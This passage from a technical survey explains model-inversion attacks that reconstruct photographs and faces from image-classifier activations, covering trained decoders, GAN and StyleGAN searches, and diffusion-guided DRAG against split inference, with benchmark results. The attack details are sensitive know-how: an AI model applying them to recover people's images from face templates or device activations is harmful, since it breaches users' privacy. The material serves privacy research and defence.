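An error of 100% corresponds to a randomly chosen test photograph, which is an easy baseline to beat. A decoder that ignored the activations and always returned the average of all photographs would score roughly 71%, because the squared distance between two independent photographs is on average twice the squared distance from one photograph to the average. Compared with the average photograph, an error of 58% from fc8 is a modest improvement, and from pool5 onwards the search does no better in pixel terms.

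Part of the remaining error comes from the decoders. The 46% error at fc6 is from a later decoder with the same kind of loss but more convolutional layers, while the original decoder's error was 51%. The errors in the table are therefore upper limits on what AlexNet discards.

### The recoloured apple

Correct colours in a reconstruction don't prove that the activations encode colour, because a decoder that detected only the presence of grass would make it green and usually be right. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions. AlexNet labelled the red apple a pomegranate, the green one a Granny Smith and the blue one a croquet ball, each with a confidence above 90%. The fc8 decoder reconstructed the colour precisely in each case.

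The label alone might explain this, since Granny Smiths are green. To test this, Dosovitskiy and Brox also gave the decoder two altered versions of each set of scores. One kept only the five largest scores and set the rest to zero, and the other set the five largest to zero and kept the remaining 995. Removing the top five barely affected the quality of the reconstruction, but the top five alone were not enough. The decoder therefore gets most of its information from the scores of classes to which AlexNet assigns very low probability. Other photographs in the supplement gave the same result.

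The test with only five scores may exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the decoder was never trained on inputs with 995 zeros. The other half of the result is more reliable, because it shows directly that the image can be recovered without the scores that determine the label. Softmax removes little information from the scores, so the finding also applies to predicted probabilities, and therefore to services that return the full list of them.

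A label contains little information by itself. In a related test, Dosovitskiy and Brox set a single fc8 score, such as the one for school buses, and left all others at zero. The output looked like the average of all images in that class, and only some of these averages were interpretable.

### Which activations matter, and how exactly

Dosovitskiy and Brox also damaged the activations before passing them to the decoders. In one test, called binarisation, they kept the sign of each activation but gave all the non-zero ones the same size. Activations are never negative after the ReLU, except in fc8, so in the other layers only the pattern of zeros and non-zeros remained. In another test, they set a random half of the activations to zero. In both tests, they rescaled the resulting vector to its original length.

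Binarising the activations hardly affected reconstructions from fc7, and it affected those from fc6 even less. At fc6, nearly all the image information the decoder can use is in the pattern of which activations are zero. That pattern takes 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes, compared with 16 kilobytes for the activations at four bytes each.

Zeroing a random half of the activations did more harm than binarising them. This is surprising for fc6 and fc7, because AlexNet was trained with dropout, the same kind of random deletion, in these two layers. When Dosovitskiy and Brox combined binarisation with deletion, deleting at random made the images from fc6 and fc7 substantially worse, while deleting the smaller half of the non-zero activations made them only slightly worse. They tentatively suggest that the size of an activation in these layers indicates how important it is and adds little else about the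 image.

Coarsely rounding activations saves bandwidth, but it may do little to protect images. At fc6, even the coarsest possible rounding left the reconstruction almost unchanged.

### What training for classification discards

A reconstruction from fc6 could be blurred because AlexNet's training discarded detail irrelevant to the label, or because 4,096 numbers are too few to represent a photograph. To separate these causes, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with the same architecture as AlexNet followed by a decoder. They trained the AlexNet layers along with the decoder, solely to reproduce the photograph.

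The autoencoders had much lower errors at the deeper layers. Their reconstruction from pool5 was almost perfect, so 9,216 numbers are enough for a close copy of a photograph when a network learns to use them that way. Their images from the fully connected layers were also blurred, but far less than those from the ordinary AlexNet. Dosovitskiy and Brox take the gap between the two errors as an estimate of the information that AlexNet loses because it is trained to predict labels rather than to reconstruct images.

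The autoencoder's error was surprisingly high at the first layer, and its best reconstructions came from conv4. This is probably because conv1 moves in steps of four pixels and pooling follows, which loses some fine detail whatever the weights are. The error fell considerably without the four-pixel steps. A deeper autoencoder also has more layers in which to learn a prior, which slightly sharpens its images until the layers become too small.

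Classification training also seems to produce the robustness described above. The autoencoders' reconstructions were very sensitive to binarisation and deletion, so an on-off code like the one in fc6 does not arise in every network with this architecture.

### Details that were never in the activations

A decoder's prior can supply information that its input lacks. Besides AlexNet, Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted the older descriptors HOG and SIFT, which they computed from greyscale copies of the photographs. The decoders still had to produce colour images, and they often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. Where the colour was hard to predict, as with people, they left some areas grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

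The decoder for HOG also recovered the overall brightness, although HOG normalises brightness away. Making the input image ten times brighter or darker hardly changed the reconstruction, so the decoder must have inferred the brightness from other clues, such as the direction of edges across the picture and the kind of scene.

This guesswork reduces pixel error. The normalised error for HOG was 24%, compared with 63% for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search and 61% for HOGgles. However, a green lawn in such a reconstruction is very weak evidence about the particular photograph. The apple experiment avoids this problem because the three photographs differed only in hue, so the difference between the reconstructions had to come from the activations.

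Dosovitskiy and Brox also gave the decoders random activations instead of ones computed from a photograph. They drew each activation separately from the range of values it takes across 4,096 real images. The decoder for pool5 produced images resembling abstract art, but the decoders for the fully connected layers produced fairly realistic scenes. A plausible picture therefore doesn't prove that the activations came from a similar image.

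### Speed and access

A decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor. Dosovitskiy and Brox compare this with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, which makes the decoder about 1,200 times faster.

Most of the computation happens in advance, when the decoders are trained. Each layer of each classifier needs its own decoder, trained with dozens of passes over a large collection of images. A change to the classifier's weights may make the decoder useless.

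A decoder also needs no gradients from the network it inverts, because it trains only on images and their activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox demonstrated this on local binary patterns, a descriptor that records which of a pixel's eight neighbours are brighter than the pixel itself. Each comparison has only two outcomes, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the descriptor unchanged and gives a gradient search no direction for adjusting the image. The decoder reached an error of 38%. Dosovitskiy and Brox also mention recordings from a real brain as a case that gradient search could not handle directly.

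This is what makes a black-box attack possible.

### Inversion as an attack

Others soon used trained inverses to study privacy. *PrivyNet* (2017), a framework for releasing activations so that others can train classifiers on them, defined the loss of privacy as the PSNR of the images that a trained reconstruction network could recover. A higher PSNR meant a greater loss. Mai, Cao and Yuen (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, attacked face recognition systems, which store a set of activations from a deep network as a template for each person. They trained an inverse network on two face collections, enlarged with artificial faces, and assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the target person or the internals of the face recognition network. They compared each reconstruction with the photograph behind the template and with other photographs of the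 same person. The second comparison matters because a reconstruction that isn't a faithful copy of the original photograph can still be dangerous if it passes as the person.

In 2019, Zecheng He and colleagues applied the search and the trained inverse to split inference. They also added a query-free attack, which runs the search on a surrogate for the network's first layers.

He et al. attacked two small classifiers. LeNet-5, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, was trained on MNIST's greyscale handwritten digits. The other network, with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They split LeNet-5 after its first or second convolutional layer and the CIFAR-10 network after its first, fourth or sixth. For every split except those after the first layer, the device applied the ReLU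 before sending the activations.

Their white-box search uses total variation with β = 1. It runs for 500 steps on shallow layers and 5,000 smaller steps on deep ones.

The black-box attack trains a decoder to minimize squared pixel error, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did. He et al. varied what the attacker could submit to the device's layers: the classifier's own training images, different images of the same kind, or random noise. The decoder's architecture was unrelated to that of the device's layers.

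To train the surrogate layers, the query-free attacker needs labelled images, either the original training set or similar ones. This attacker may know the architecture of the missing layers or have to guess it.

The table gives the SSIM for each attack, with 0.3 again as the limit of recognisability.

| Attack and what the attacker has | MNIST, layer 1 | MNIST, layer 2 | CIFAR-10, layer 1 | CIFAR-10, layer 4 | CIFAR-10, layer 6 |
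|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the true weights | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Decoder, original training images | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Decoder, similar images | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Decoder, random noise | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Surrogate, original images, known architecture | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Surrogate, similar images, known architecture | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
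| Surrogate, original images, guessed architecture | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Surrogate, similar images, guessed architecture | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Keeping the weights secret gave almost no protection against an attacker who could submit suitable images. The decoder matched or beat the white-box search at nearly every split and was clearly better at the deepest split in each network. The decoder has learned what digits or small photographs look like, though it has no better access to the network, whereas the search relies only on the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

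The attacker doesn't need the original training images either. Decoders trained on similar images worked about as well, except at the sixth layer. Decoders trained on noise did much worse at most splits, but at the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network they did as well as any. That layer turns each patch of 27 pixel values into 64 weighted sums, with no ReLU to remove the negative ones, so it probably discards almost nothing and leaves little for the decoder to fill in from what it learned about images. Deeper layers discard information that only a decoder trained on realistic images can fill in.

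Losing the ability to submit images hurt the attacker far more, most visibly at the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network. When He and colleagues instead let the attacker submit images and fit the surrogate to the recorded activations, the search scored 0.69, as good as with the true weights. The problem is evidently not the use of a surrogate but that training it only to produce correct labels doesn't constrain the missing layers enough. The results are also erratic, since a guessed architecture did better than the correct one at this split when both used the original training images.

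Based on these experiments, He and colleagues recommended keeping at least one fully connected layer on the device. When they split LeNet-5 at every layer in turn, the reconstructions became much worse at the first fully connected layer. They attributed this to such a layer mixing the whole picture together and usually having fewer outputs than inputs. But they ran this comparison only with the query-free attack, the weakest of the three. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders had already recovered colours and rough positions from all three of AlexNet's fully connected layers. A fully connected layer removes detail, but the LeNet-5 experiment doesn't show how much an attacker with recorded pairs could still recover.

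### The same attacks on faces

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and handwritten digits are rarely private. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, reran both of He and colleagues' main attacks on ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional classifier, using celebrity portraits of 64 by 64 pixels. They split the portraits so that no person appeared in both the classifier's training set and the images available to the attacker. They also included a search with a deep image prior. The table gives PSNR in decibels, followed by LPIPS.

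| Attack | Early split | Middle split | Late split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, total variation | 24.1 / 0.27 | 21.3 / 0.41 | 14.1 / 0.64 |
| Search, deep image prior | 28.9 / 0.12 | 24.0 / 0.28 | 19.1 / 0.51 |
| Trained inverse | 25.1 / 0.24 | 23.0 / 0.28 | 20.8 / 0.29 |

At the early split, the search with a deep image prior is clearly the best of the three methods. The activations there still determine most of the picture, and a search can keep correcting its image until the activations match, while a decoder produces its image in a single pass. At deeper splits, the results of both searches worsen quickly, but the decoder's hardly do. Its LPIPS rises only from 0.24 to 0.29, and at the late split it has the best result on both measures. Decoders work well on faces because portraits resemble one another and their average already looks like a face. Some of the likeness at the late split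 may therefore come from features that faces share rather than from the activations.

Qiu and colleagues' comparison also included GLASS, an attack that searches among the outputs of a pretrained face generator. At the late split, the decoder had a slightly higher PSNR than GLASS (20.8 against 20.3), but GLASS had the better LPIPS (0.24 against 0.29). This is expected because the decoder returns an average, while GLASS must return a sharp face.

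## Adversarial training and GANs as image priors

A decoder trained on squared pixel error averages over the images that fit the activations, so it blurs any details the activations don't determine. In a 2016 follow-up paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox kept the decoder but trained it with a loss that rewards realistic detail. They called this family of losses deep perceptual similarity metrics (DeePSiM). The decoder still reconstructs each image in a single pass, without any search.

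### A loss with three terms

Training involves three networks. The generator G turns activations into an image, like the earlier decoder. The comparator C is a fixed network that computes activations of its own for any image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. For photographs xᵢ with activations yᵢ, the generator's loss is

L = λ_feat Σ ‖C(G(yᵢ)) − C(xᵢ)‖² − λ_adv Σ log D(G(yᵢ)) + λ_img Σ ‖G(yᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

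The first term compares the reconstruction with the photograph after both have passed through the comparator, usually AlexNet up to pool5. These activations change little when a detail moves slightly, but a lot when an edge or a texture disappears. Drawing blades of grass in slightly wrong places therefore increases this term less than smearing them into an even green. Pixel error is often lower for the smeared version.

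The second term is an adversarial loss, taken from the generative adversarial networks (GANs) that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The discriminator trains alongside the generator and learns to assign high probabilities to photographs and low ones to generated images. A generated image with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7, so the generator reduces the sum by producing images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from photographs. The term acts as a learned image prior, mainly for local texture, because the discriminator averages its features over the whole image before computing a probability.

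The third term is the old pixel error. Dosovitskiy and Brox set λ_feat to 0.01, λ_adv to 100 and λ_img to 2 × 10⁻⁶. These weights do not reflect the importance of the terms, since the feature and pixel terms add up differences over many positions, while the discriminator gives one number per image. To keep the discriminator from becoming too good too early, they paused its training whenever its loss fell below a tenth of the generator's adversarial loss.

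Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained generators for fc6 with parts of the loss missing. Pixel error alone gave the usual blurry images. Pixel error with the adversarial term gave sharp images of objects that were not in the photograph, because any realistic picture that roughly matches the blurry image satisfies both terms. Pixel error with the activation distance gave very noisy images, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi's search does with a weak prior. Leaving out only the pixel error did the least harm. The results resembled those of the full loss, though training became more sensitive to its settings and, according to their preprint, the images had artefacts along their borders.

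### Matching the activations or matching the image

Dosovitskiy and Brox distinguish two kinds of inverse. Writing Φ for the classifier up to the chosen layer, φ for a set of activations and x for a photograph, the two conditions are

Φ(Φ_R⁻¹(φ)) ≈ φ

Φ_L⁻¹(Φ(x)) ≈ x

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search approximates the right inverse, Φ_R⁻¹, which returns an image that reproduces the activations. The squared-error decoder approximates the left inverse, Φ_L⁻¹, which returns the original photograph.

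The toy layer that outputs the sum of two pixels has a simple right inverse, which gives each pixel half the sum. It has no exact left inverse, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both sum to 1 and a function can return only one of them. No layer that gives two photographs the same activations has an exact left inverse either. An attacker wants a left inverse but can only test for a right inverse, because testing for a left inverse requires the original image.

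The table shows the normalised errors of DeePSiM and the other two methods on AlexNet, in per cent. Dosovitskiy and Brox did not report activation errors for the original decoder.

| Layer | Search: image / activations | Squared-error decoder: image | DeePSiM: image / activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 71 / 19 | 35 | 43 / 37 |
| fc6 | 80 / 19 | 51 | 55 / 48 |
| fc7 | 82 / 16 | 56 | 61 / 45 |
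| fc8 | 84 / 9 | 58 | 63 / 29 |

The preprint and the published version have the same figures. According to Dosovitskiy and Brox's first paper, the decoder's error is roughly twice as large from fc6 as from pool5, but in these figures it is only about one and a half times as large (51 against 35). The first paper's comparison refers to a plotted curve, so the table is more reliable.

DeePSiM has a higher image error than the decoder at every layer and a higher activation error than the search. The fairest comparison is with the decoder of the same design trained on pixel error alone. At fc6, the new loss raised the image error from 46% to 55% and lowered the activation error from 79% to 48%.

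The second figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the generator was trained to match pool5, and AlexNet computes fc6 directly from pool5. Dosovitskiy and Brox also tried a comparator trained on unlabelled video and got errors of 51% and 57%. The improvement in activation error is smaller but still considerable, which matters for a black-box attacker, who cannot use the classifier's own layers as the comparator.

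Images reconstructed from pool5 look nearly perfect. Those from the fully connected layers keep the colours and positions of large objects, and some simple objects and landscapes look almost right even from fc8. Dosovitskiy and Brox also repeatedly fed the reconstructions back into AlexNet and inverted the new activations. The images began to change significantly only after four to eight rounds, whereas those from the generator trained on pixel error quickly drifted from the original.

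### Drawing several pre-images

DeePSiM returns one image for each set of activations, although many images would fit. Dosovitskiy and Brox named this as an open problem. They report that feeding random numbers into the generator along with the activations does not solve it. The training data contain only one photograph per set of activations, and no term in the loss encourages the generator to produce a different image. Two of the three terms penalise different images, because they measure the distance from that photograph.

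Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained a model of the probability of every image given the activations h:

p(x | h) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, h)

The model, a version of PixelCNN++, samples the image one value at a time from top left to bottom right, basing each value on the earlier ones. If two photographs fit equally well, a perfectly trained model samples each half the time instead of returning their average. Squared pixel error corresponds to the special case in which every pixel independently follows a normal distribution with the same variance.

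Nash and colleagues inverted small classifiers that had two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and a final layer of class scores. For 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs, images sampled from the first layer's activations were almost indistinguishable from the original. Those sampled from the fully connected layer's activations varied widely but still shared the original's colours, textures and object structure.

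They checked the samples by passing them back through the classifier. For the first layer, a sample's activations were on average about ten times closer to the target than those of the nearest training photograph. For the fully connected layer, the training photograph was closer, with a distance of 0.53, against 0.74 for a random sample and 0.58 for the best of ten. So the samples for this layer were plausible guesses but not very accurate pre-images.

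Samples can also reveal information that an average hides. Nash and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits at varying positions and angles, with a pooling step that discards position. The squared-error decoder produced a blur, while the samples showed digits in different places but with the right handwriting style and slant. A blurry reconstruction is therefore an unreliable sign of safety, because the loss of one property, here the position, can hide others that the activations still contain.

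Drawing pixels one at a time is slow and becomes harder with larger images. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, worked with a compressed code instead. They first trained an autoencoder that turns an image of 128 by 128 pixels into a code e of 128 numbers and back. They then trained an invertible network t, which takes the activations φ as a second input and computes

v = t(e | φ)

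The loss for each training image is

½ ‖t(e | φ)‖² − log |det ∇t(e | φ)|

The first part pulls v towards zero, and the second keeps the network from squeezing all codes into one point. Together they give v a standard normal distribution regardless of the activations, so v holds only information that the activations lack. To draw a pre-image, one picks a random v, runs t backwards with the target activations and decodes the result. Image content that stays the same across many draws is information the layer has kept.

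Rombach and colleagues applied this to FaceNet, a face recognition network, with 250 draws for each of 100 portraits. The variation between draws grew roughly exponentially with depth, and the pose in particular varied more. Glasses stayed visible at every layer they tested, so FaceNet apparently treats them as part of a person's identity.

On AlexNet, their samples had an FID of 23.6 from the last convolutional layer, 26.4 from fc8 and 27.4 from the softmax probabilities. DeePSiM had 25.2 and 36.1 from the two layers, but failed on the softmax probabilities, with 352.6. However, FID measures only realism, and a code of 128 numbers cannot hold enough detail to reproduce a photograph closely, even when an early layer's activations contain enough to do so. In 2026, Perera and colleagues still draw samples, but from a distribution centred on a predicted image, and they use flow matching to supply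 the detail.

### From class scores to a convincing picture

By 2021, GANs had become much better at generating varied photographs. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted BigGAN, which normally generates an image for a given class label, to take a classifier's full list of 1,000 scores instead. The generator also receives 120 random numbers. The scores set the scale and offset of the numbers in each of the generator's normalisation layers, rather than entering it as an ordinary input.

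The loss has only an adversarial term. The discriminator computes a feature vector Ψ(x) for the image and rates the image with

D(x, s) = w₁ᵀΨ(x) + (W₂s)ᵀΨ(x)

where training sets the weights w₁ and W₂. The first part rates how natural the image looks, and the second how well it fits the scores. A realistic picture of the wrong scene therefore gets a low rating, which prevents the failure that Dosovitskiy and Brox saw when they combined pixel error with an ordinary discriminator.

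Teterwak and colleagues inverted three ImageNet classifiers at 64 by 64 pixels: Inception-V3, a standard ResNet-152, and a robust ResNet-152, whose training included images altered to mislead it. Four people compared reconstructions from the robust network with those of a retrained DeePSiM generator, and judged the robust network's closer to the original in 87.5% of cases. DeePSiM scored slightly better on LPIPS, at 0.309 against 0.314. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the activation term in DeePSiM's training loss, which is so similar to LPIPS that the generator was in effect trained to score well on it.

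At a quick glance, the best reconstructions could pass for the original images. They usually preserve colours, textures and backgrounds, but not left-right orientation, exact positions or the number of objects, such as the hockey players in one scene. In a reconstruction from one of the two standard classifiers, a red T-shirt became purple with a different design. Using new random numbers mostly changes pose, size and position, and often mirrors the image horizontally but never turns it upside down.

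Teterwak and colleagues then classified the reconstructions. When the robust network had labelled a photograph correctly, the reconstruction received the same label only 54% of the time. For the standard ResNet, the figure was 49%. A true pre-image of the scores would always receive the same label, so even a generator trained to fit the scores often misses them. This gives a search an advantage here.

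### Searching inside a pretrained generator

*GAN You See Me?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined such a search with a GAN to attack split inference. The attack, GLASS, searches for an input to a pretrained generator whose output produces the target activations. The generator is a StyleGAN, a type of GAN best known for realistic faces, so every candidate image is a face or close to one. The attacker can reuse the same generator for other layers and classifiers.

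StyleGAN has a mapping network, which turns random numbers z into a vector w, and a synthesis network, which uses w to build the image from coarse to fine. For a 64 by 64 pixel image, w enters the synthesis network at ten points. Normally the ten copies are identical, but an attacker can change each one separately. The space of all sets of ten vectors is called W+.

GLASS searches in two stages. In the first, it minimises

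‖Φ(G(z)) − Φ₀‖² + λR(z) + α TV(G(z))

over z. TV is total variation, and R keeps z close to the normal distribution that StyleGAN's inputs follow in training, without which the faces become distorted. The second stage makes ten copies of the resulting w and adjusts them individually, with the same objective minus R. A small step in z changes many aspects of the face at once, which helps the search escape from local minima but rules out fine corrections. The ten vectors allow those corrections, because they control different levels of detail.

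The first stage tends to get stuck with deep layers. Li and colleagues therefore added GLASS++, which replaces that stage with a trained encoder. The encoder turns the activations directly into ten starting vectors, which the search then refines.

They attacked a ResNet-18 that rates celebrity portraits as attractive or not, using a StyleGAN trained on portraits of other people, and averaged the results over 40 images. With a split after the third block, GLASS reached an LPIPS of 0.140, against 0.298 for the search with a deep image prior. GLASS++ reached an SSIM of 0.833, against 0.685 for a trained inverse. From the fifth block, GLASS still produced faces that closely resembled the originals, while the other searches revealed nothing useful. (NIQE, a quality measure that needs no original, nevertheless gave its best score at this depth to the deep image prior, whose images were almost pure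 noise.)

Qiu and colleagues argued that GLASS does not use everything a GAN has learned. Their method, progressive feature optimisation, starts in much the same way, with a search over many random z and then over w. It then divides the synthesis network into blocks and works through them in order:

1. It runs the first block and treats the block's output as a new set of adjustable numbers.
2. It adjusts these numbers and w together, so that the image produced by the remaining blocks comes closer to the target activations.
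3. It passes the result through the next block and repeats the procedure there, until only the last block remains.

The early blocks determine the overall shape of the face, and the later ones determine its details. Because the search can change a block's output directly, it can reach images that StyleGAN would not generate from any w. To keep these images realistic, the method limits the sum of the absolute changes at each block.

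The next table gives PSNR in decibels and LPIPS for Qiu and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18 with 64-by-64-pixel portraits. It includes results for two attacks from the previous section for comparison. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits that also supplied the target images, and FFHQ is a separate collection of 70,000 faces.

| Attack | Source of the prior | Early split | Middle split | Late split |
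|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, deep image prior | none | 28.9 / 0.12 | 24.0 / 0.28 | 19.1 / 0.51 |
| Trained inverse | CelebA | 25.1 / 0.24 | 23.0 / 0.28 | 20.8 / 0.29 |
| GLASS | CelebA | 29.3 / 0.09 | 25.5 / 0.15 | 20.3 / 0.24 |
| Progressive optimisation | CelebA | 33.1 / 0.05 | 27.4 / 0.12 | 21.8 / 0.22 |
| GLASS | FFHQ | 27.9 / 0.12 | 23.4 / 0.21 | 17.9 / 0.34 |
| Progressive optimisation | FFHQ | 31.9 / 0.07 | 24.9 / 0.19 | 18.9 / 0.32 |
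| GLASS, black-box | CelebA | 18.4 / 0.27 | 16.7 / 0.31 | 13.4 / 0.37 |
| Progressive optimisation, black-box | CelebA | 19.3 / 0.26 | 17.5 / 0.29 | 14.3 / 0.36 |

With a CelebA prior and full access, progressive optimisation beats GLASS by 3.8 decibels at the early split and by 1.5 at the late one. The extra freedom helps most where the activations still determine most of the picture. Without the limit on changes, LPIPS at the late split was 0.35, worse than the 0.30 Qiu and colleagues measured when they left out the block-by-block stage. Deep activations constrain the image so little that an unrestricted search moves away from realistic faces.

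The black-box rows show how much these attacks depend on gradients. Without the weights, Qiu and colleagues used CMA, an optimiser that tries batches of candidates and shifts each new batch towards the best ones. Both GAN attacks then did worse than the plain trained inverse at every split and on both measures. The trained inverse doesn't need the weights either, so an attacker who can only submit images would do better to train a decoder.

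Li and colleagues adapted GLASS for query-free attackers, who have fewer alternatives. Their version raised the SSIM at the second block from 0.152 to 0.392, above He and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 for a recognisable image.

### Outside the generator's training domain

CelebA and FFHQ are both collections of faces, though they differ in how the faces are aligned and in the range of people and backgrounds. Replacing the CelebA prior with an FFHQ one is therefore a mild change, but progressive optimisation still lost 1.2 decibels at the early split and 2.9 at the late one. At the early split, GLASS fell slightly behind the deep image prior, which uses an untrained network. At the late split, both GAN attacks fell behind the trained inverse, although the inverse had the advantage of training on CelebA.

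The loss grows with depth, as expected, because early activations contain enough detail to correct a wrong prior, while late activations leave the generator to fill in most of the detail based on the faces it was trained on.

Li and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch by also adjusting StyleGAN's weights in a final stage after GLASS++. At the third block, the change from CelebA to FFHQ had raised LPIPS from 0.128 to 0.211, and the extra stage lowered it only to 0.199. Faces that are not centred and upright were a separate problem, because StyleGAN was trained on faces in a standard position. Li and colleagues made the generator's normally constant first layer adjustable, and they show successful reconstructions of shifted and uncropped portraits from the third block.

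Varied photographs are much harder to recover than faces. Qiu and colleagues attacked a classifier for CINIC-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, using a StyleGAN-XL trained on CIFAR-10, which has the same ten classes. Progressive optimisation reached an SSIM of 0.36 at the early split, 0.26 at the middle one and 0.16 at the late one, compared with 0.95, 0.86 and 0.70 on faces. GLASS stayed below 0.3 at every split. On the same kind of data, Li and colleagues had found that GLASS produced more vivid images than a trained inverse, with content similar to the originals. Both findings can be true, because a generator can produce a vivid picture of the right kind of object without reproducing much of the original's structure.

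Quality was also lower with larger images. Progressive optimisation with an FFHQ prior, tested against a ResNet-152 on 224 × 224 pixel portraits, reached 21.6 dB at the early split and 16.0 dB at the late one. The classifier and its task also differed, so resolution may not be the only cause.

A generator trained for inversion can fail in the same way. When Teterwak and colleagues rotated ImageNet photographs 90 degrees before classifying them, the reconstructed animals were badly distorted, while textures such as undergrowth came out fairly well. Animals in ImageNet are nearly always upright, whereas undergrowth looks much the same in any orientation. The classifier may be partly responsible, since its training data also contained few sideways animals. To reconstruct images from a camera that films streets or living rooms, an attacker would need a generator that can produce far more than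 faces.

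## Steering a pretrained diffusion model towards the target activations

The image generator Stable Diffusion can draw streets, living rooms, animals and faces, so it is a much broader image prior than a GAN trained on portraits. Lei and colleagues used it in DRAG (data reconstruction attack using guided diffusion). DRAG is a white-box search like the earlier ones, but it steers the generator instead of adjusting pixels. The generator is public, so the attacker can download it and doesn't have to train anything.

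### Adding and removing noise

A diffusion model learns from pictures that its developers have deliberately spoiled with noise. For a clean image x₀ and random noise ε, the noisy version at step t is

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The factor α_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when almost nothing of the picture remains. A network ε_θ, called the noise predictor, learns to estimate ε from x_t. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and works backwards through the steps, removing a little of the predicted noise at each one.

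Solving the formula for x₀ gives an estimate of the clean image at any point along the way:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t)) / √α_t

Suppose α_t is 0.64, so √α_t is 0.8 and √(1 − α_t) is 0.6. If a pixel has the noisy value 1.1 and the predicted noise is 0.5, the estimate of its clean value is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.0.

The estimate is much less reliable when there is more noise. If the predicted noise is off by 0.1, the estimate is off by 0.075 in this example, but by about 1 when α_t is 0.01. The noise predictor is also trained to minimise squared error, so the estimate, like the output of Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder, is an average of all the clean images that could be under the noise. It is blurry at first and sharpens as the noise decreases.

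Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it adds and removes noise in the compressed space of an autoencoder. At the model's standard size, the autoencoder compresses an image of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) into a code of 16,384 numbers. The formulas stay the same, with a noisy code z_t in place of x_t, and the decoder turns the estimated clean code into an image.

### Guidance

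Without further instructions, the generator produces an arbitrary picture. Guidance pushes each step towards pictures that meet some condition c. It rests on Bayes' rule, which in terms of gradients is

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

The noise predictor supplies the first term on the right, which points towards more natural images. The second term points towards images that fit the condition. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) took the second term from a classifier to generate images of a chosen class. Bansal and colleagues later replaced the classifier's score with any loss that has a gradient, such as one for the position of an object or the identity of a face.

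In DRAG, the condition is that the image produces the observed activations. The two terms therefore serve the same purposes as the prior and the matching term in Mahendran and Vedaldi's objective.

### One round of DRAG

Let Φ be the layers on the client, which is the user's device, and Φ₀ the activations that the server received. DRAG starts from a random code and repeats these operations at each noise level:

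1. Estimate the clean code from z_t and decode it into an image x̂₀.
2. Pass x̂₀ through Φ and measure the distance between the result and Φ₀.
3. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to z_t.
4. Take a denoising step to z_{t−1}, pushed in the direction that reduces the distance.
5. Add noise to return to level t, and start again.

After 16 rounds, the search moves on to the next noise level. With 250 levels, that makes 4,000 rounds per image.

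The second operation uses the clean estimate because Φ is usually trained only on clean images, and its output for a noisy image is unreliable. Φ₀ also comes from a clean photograph, and even that photograph would produce different activations under heavy noise. A search that compared the noisy sample's activations directly with Φ₀ would therefore partly be correcting for the noise. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*, which inverts representations used in decoding brain recordings, compares activations for a blend of the noisy sample and the clean estimate.

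For vision transformers, the distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between corresponding tokens. For convolutional networks, it is the mean squared difference. A small additional penalty keeps the pixel values of x̂₀ in their normal range.

To see how the gradient works, suppose Φ doubles a pixel and the observed activation is 1.6, so the original pixel was 0.8. The estimate of 1.0 from the example above gives an activation of 2.0, which is 0.4 too high. If the predicted noise stays the same, raising the noisy value by 0.01 raises the estimate by 0.0125 and the activation by 0.025, so the search should lower the noisy value. In the real attack, backpropagation carries the gradient through the client's layers, the autoencoder's decoder and the noise predictor. DRAG then limits the gradient's length and smooths it with Adam, a standard optimiser that combines it with gradients from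 earlier rounds. Lei and colleagues found that the smoothing helped considerably, especially at deep layers.

The denoising step is a modified version of an ordinary one:

z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_θ(z_t) + σ_t · ε

Here ẑ₀ is the estimated clean code, and the last term is fresh random noise of strength σ_t. DRAG replaces that term with

r · unit((1 − w) · σ_t · ε + w · r · unit(d)), where r = √n · σ_t

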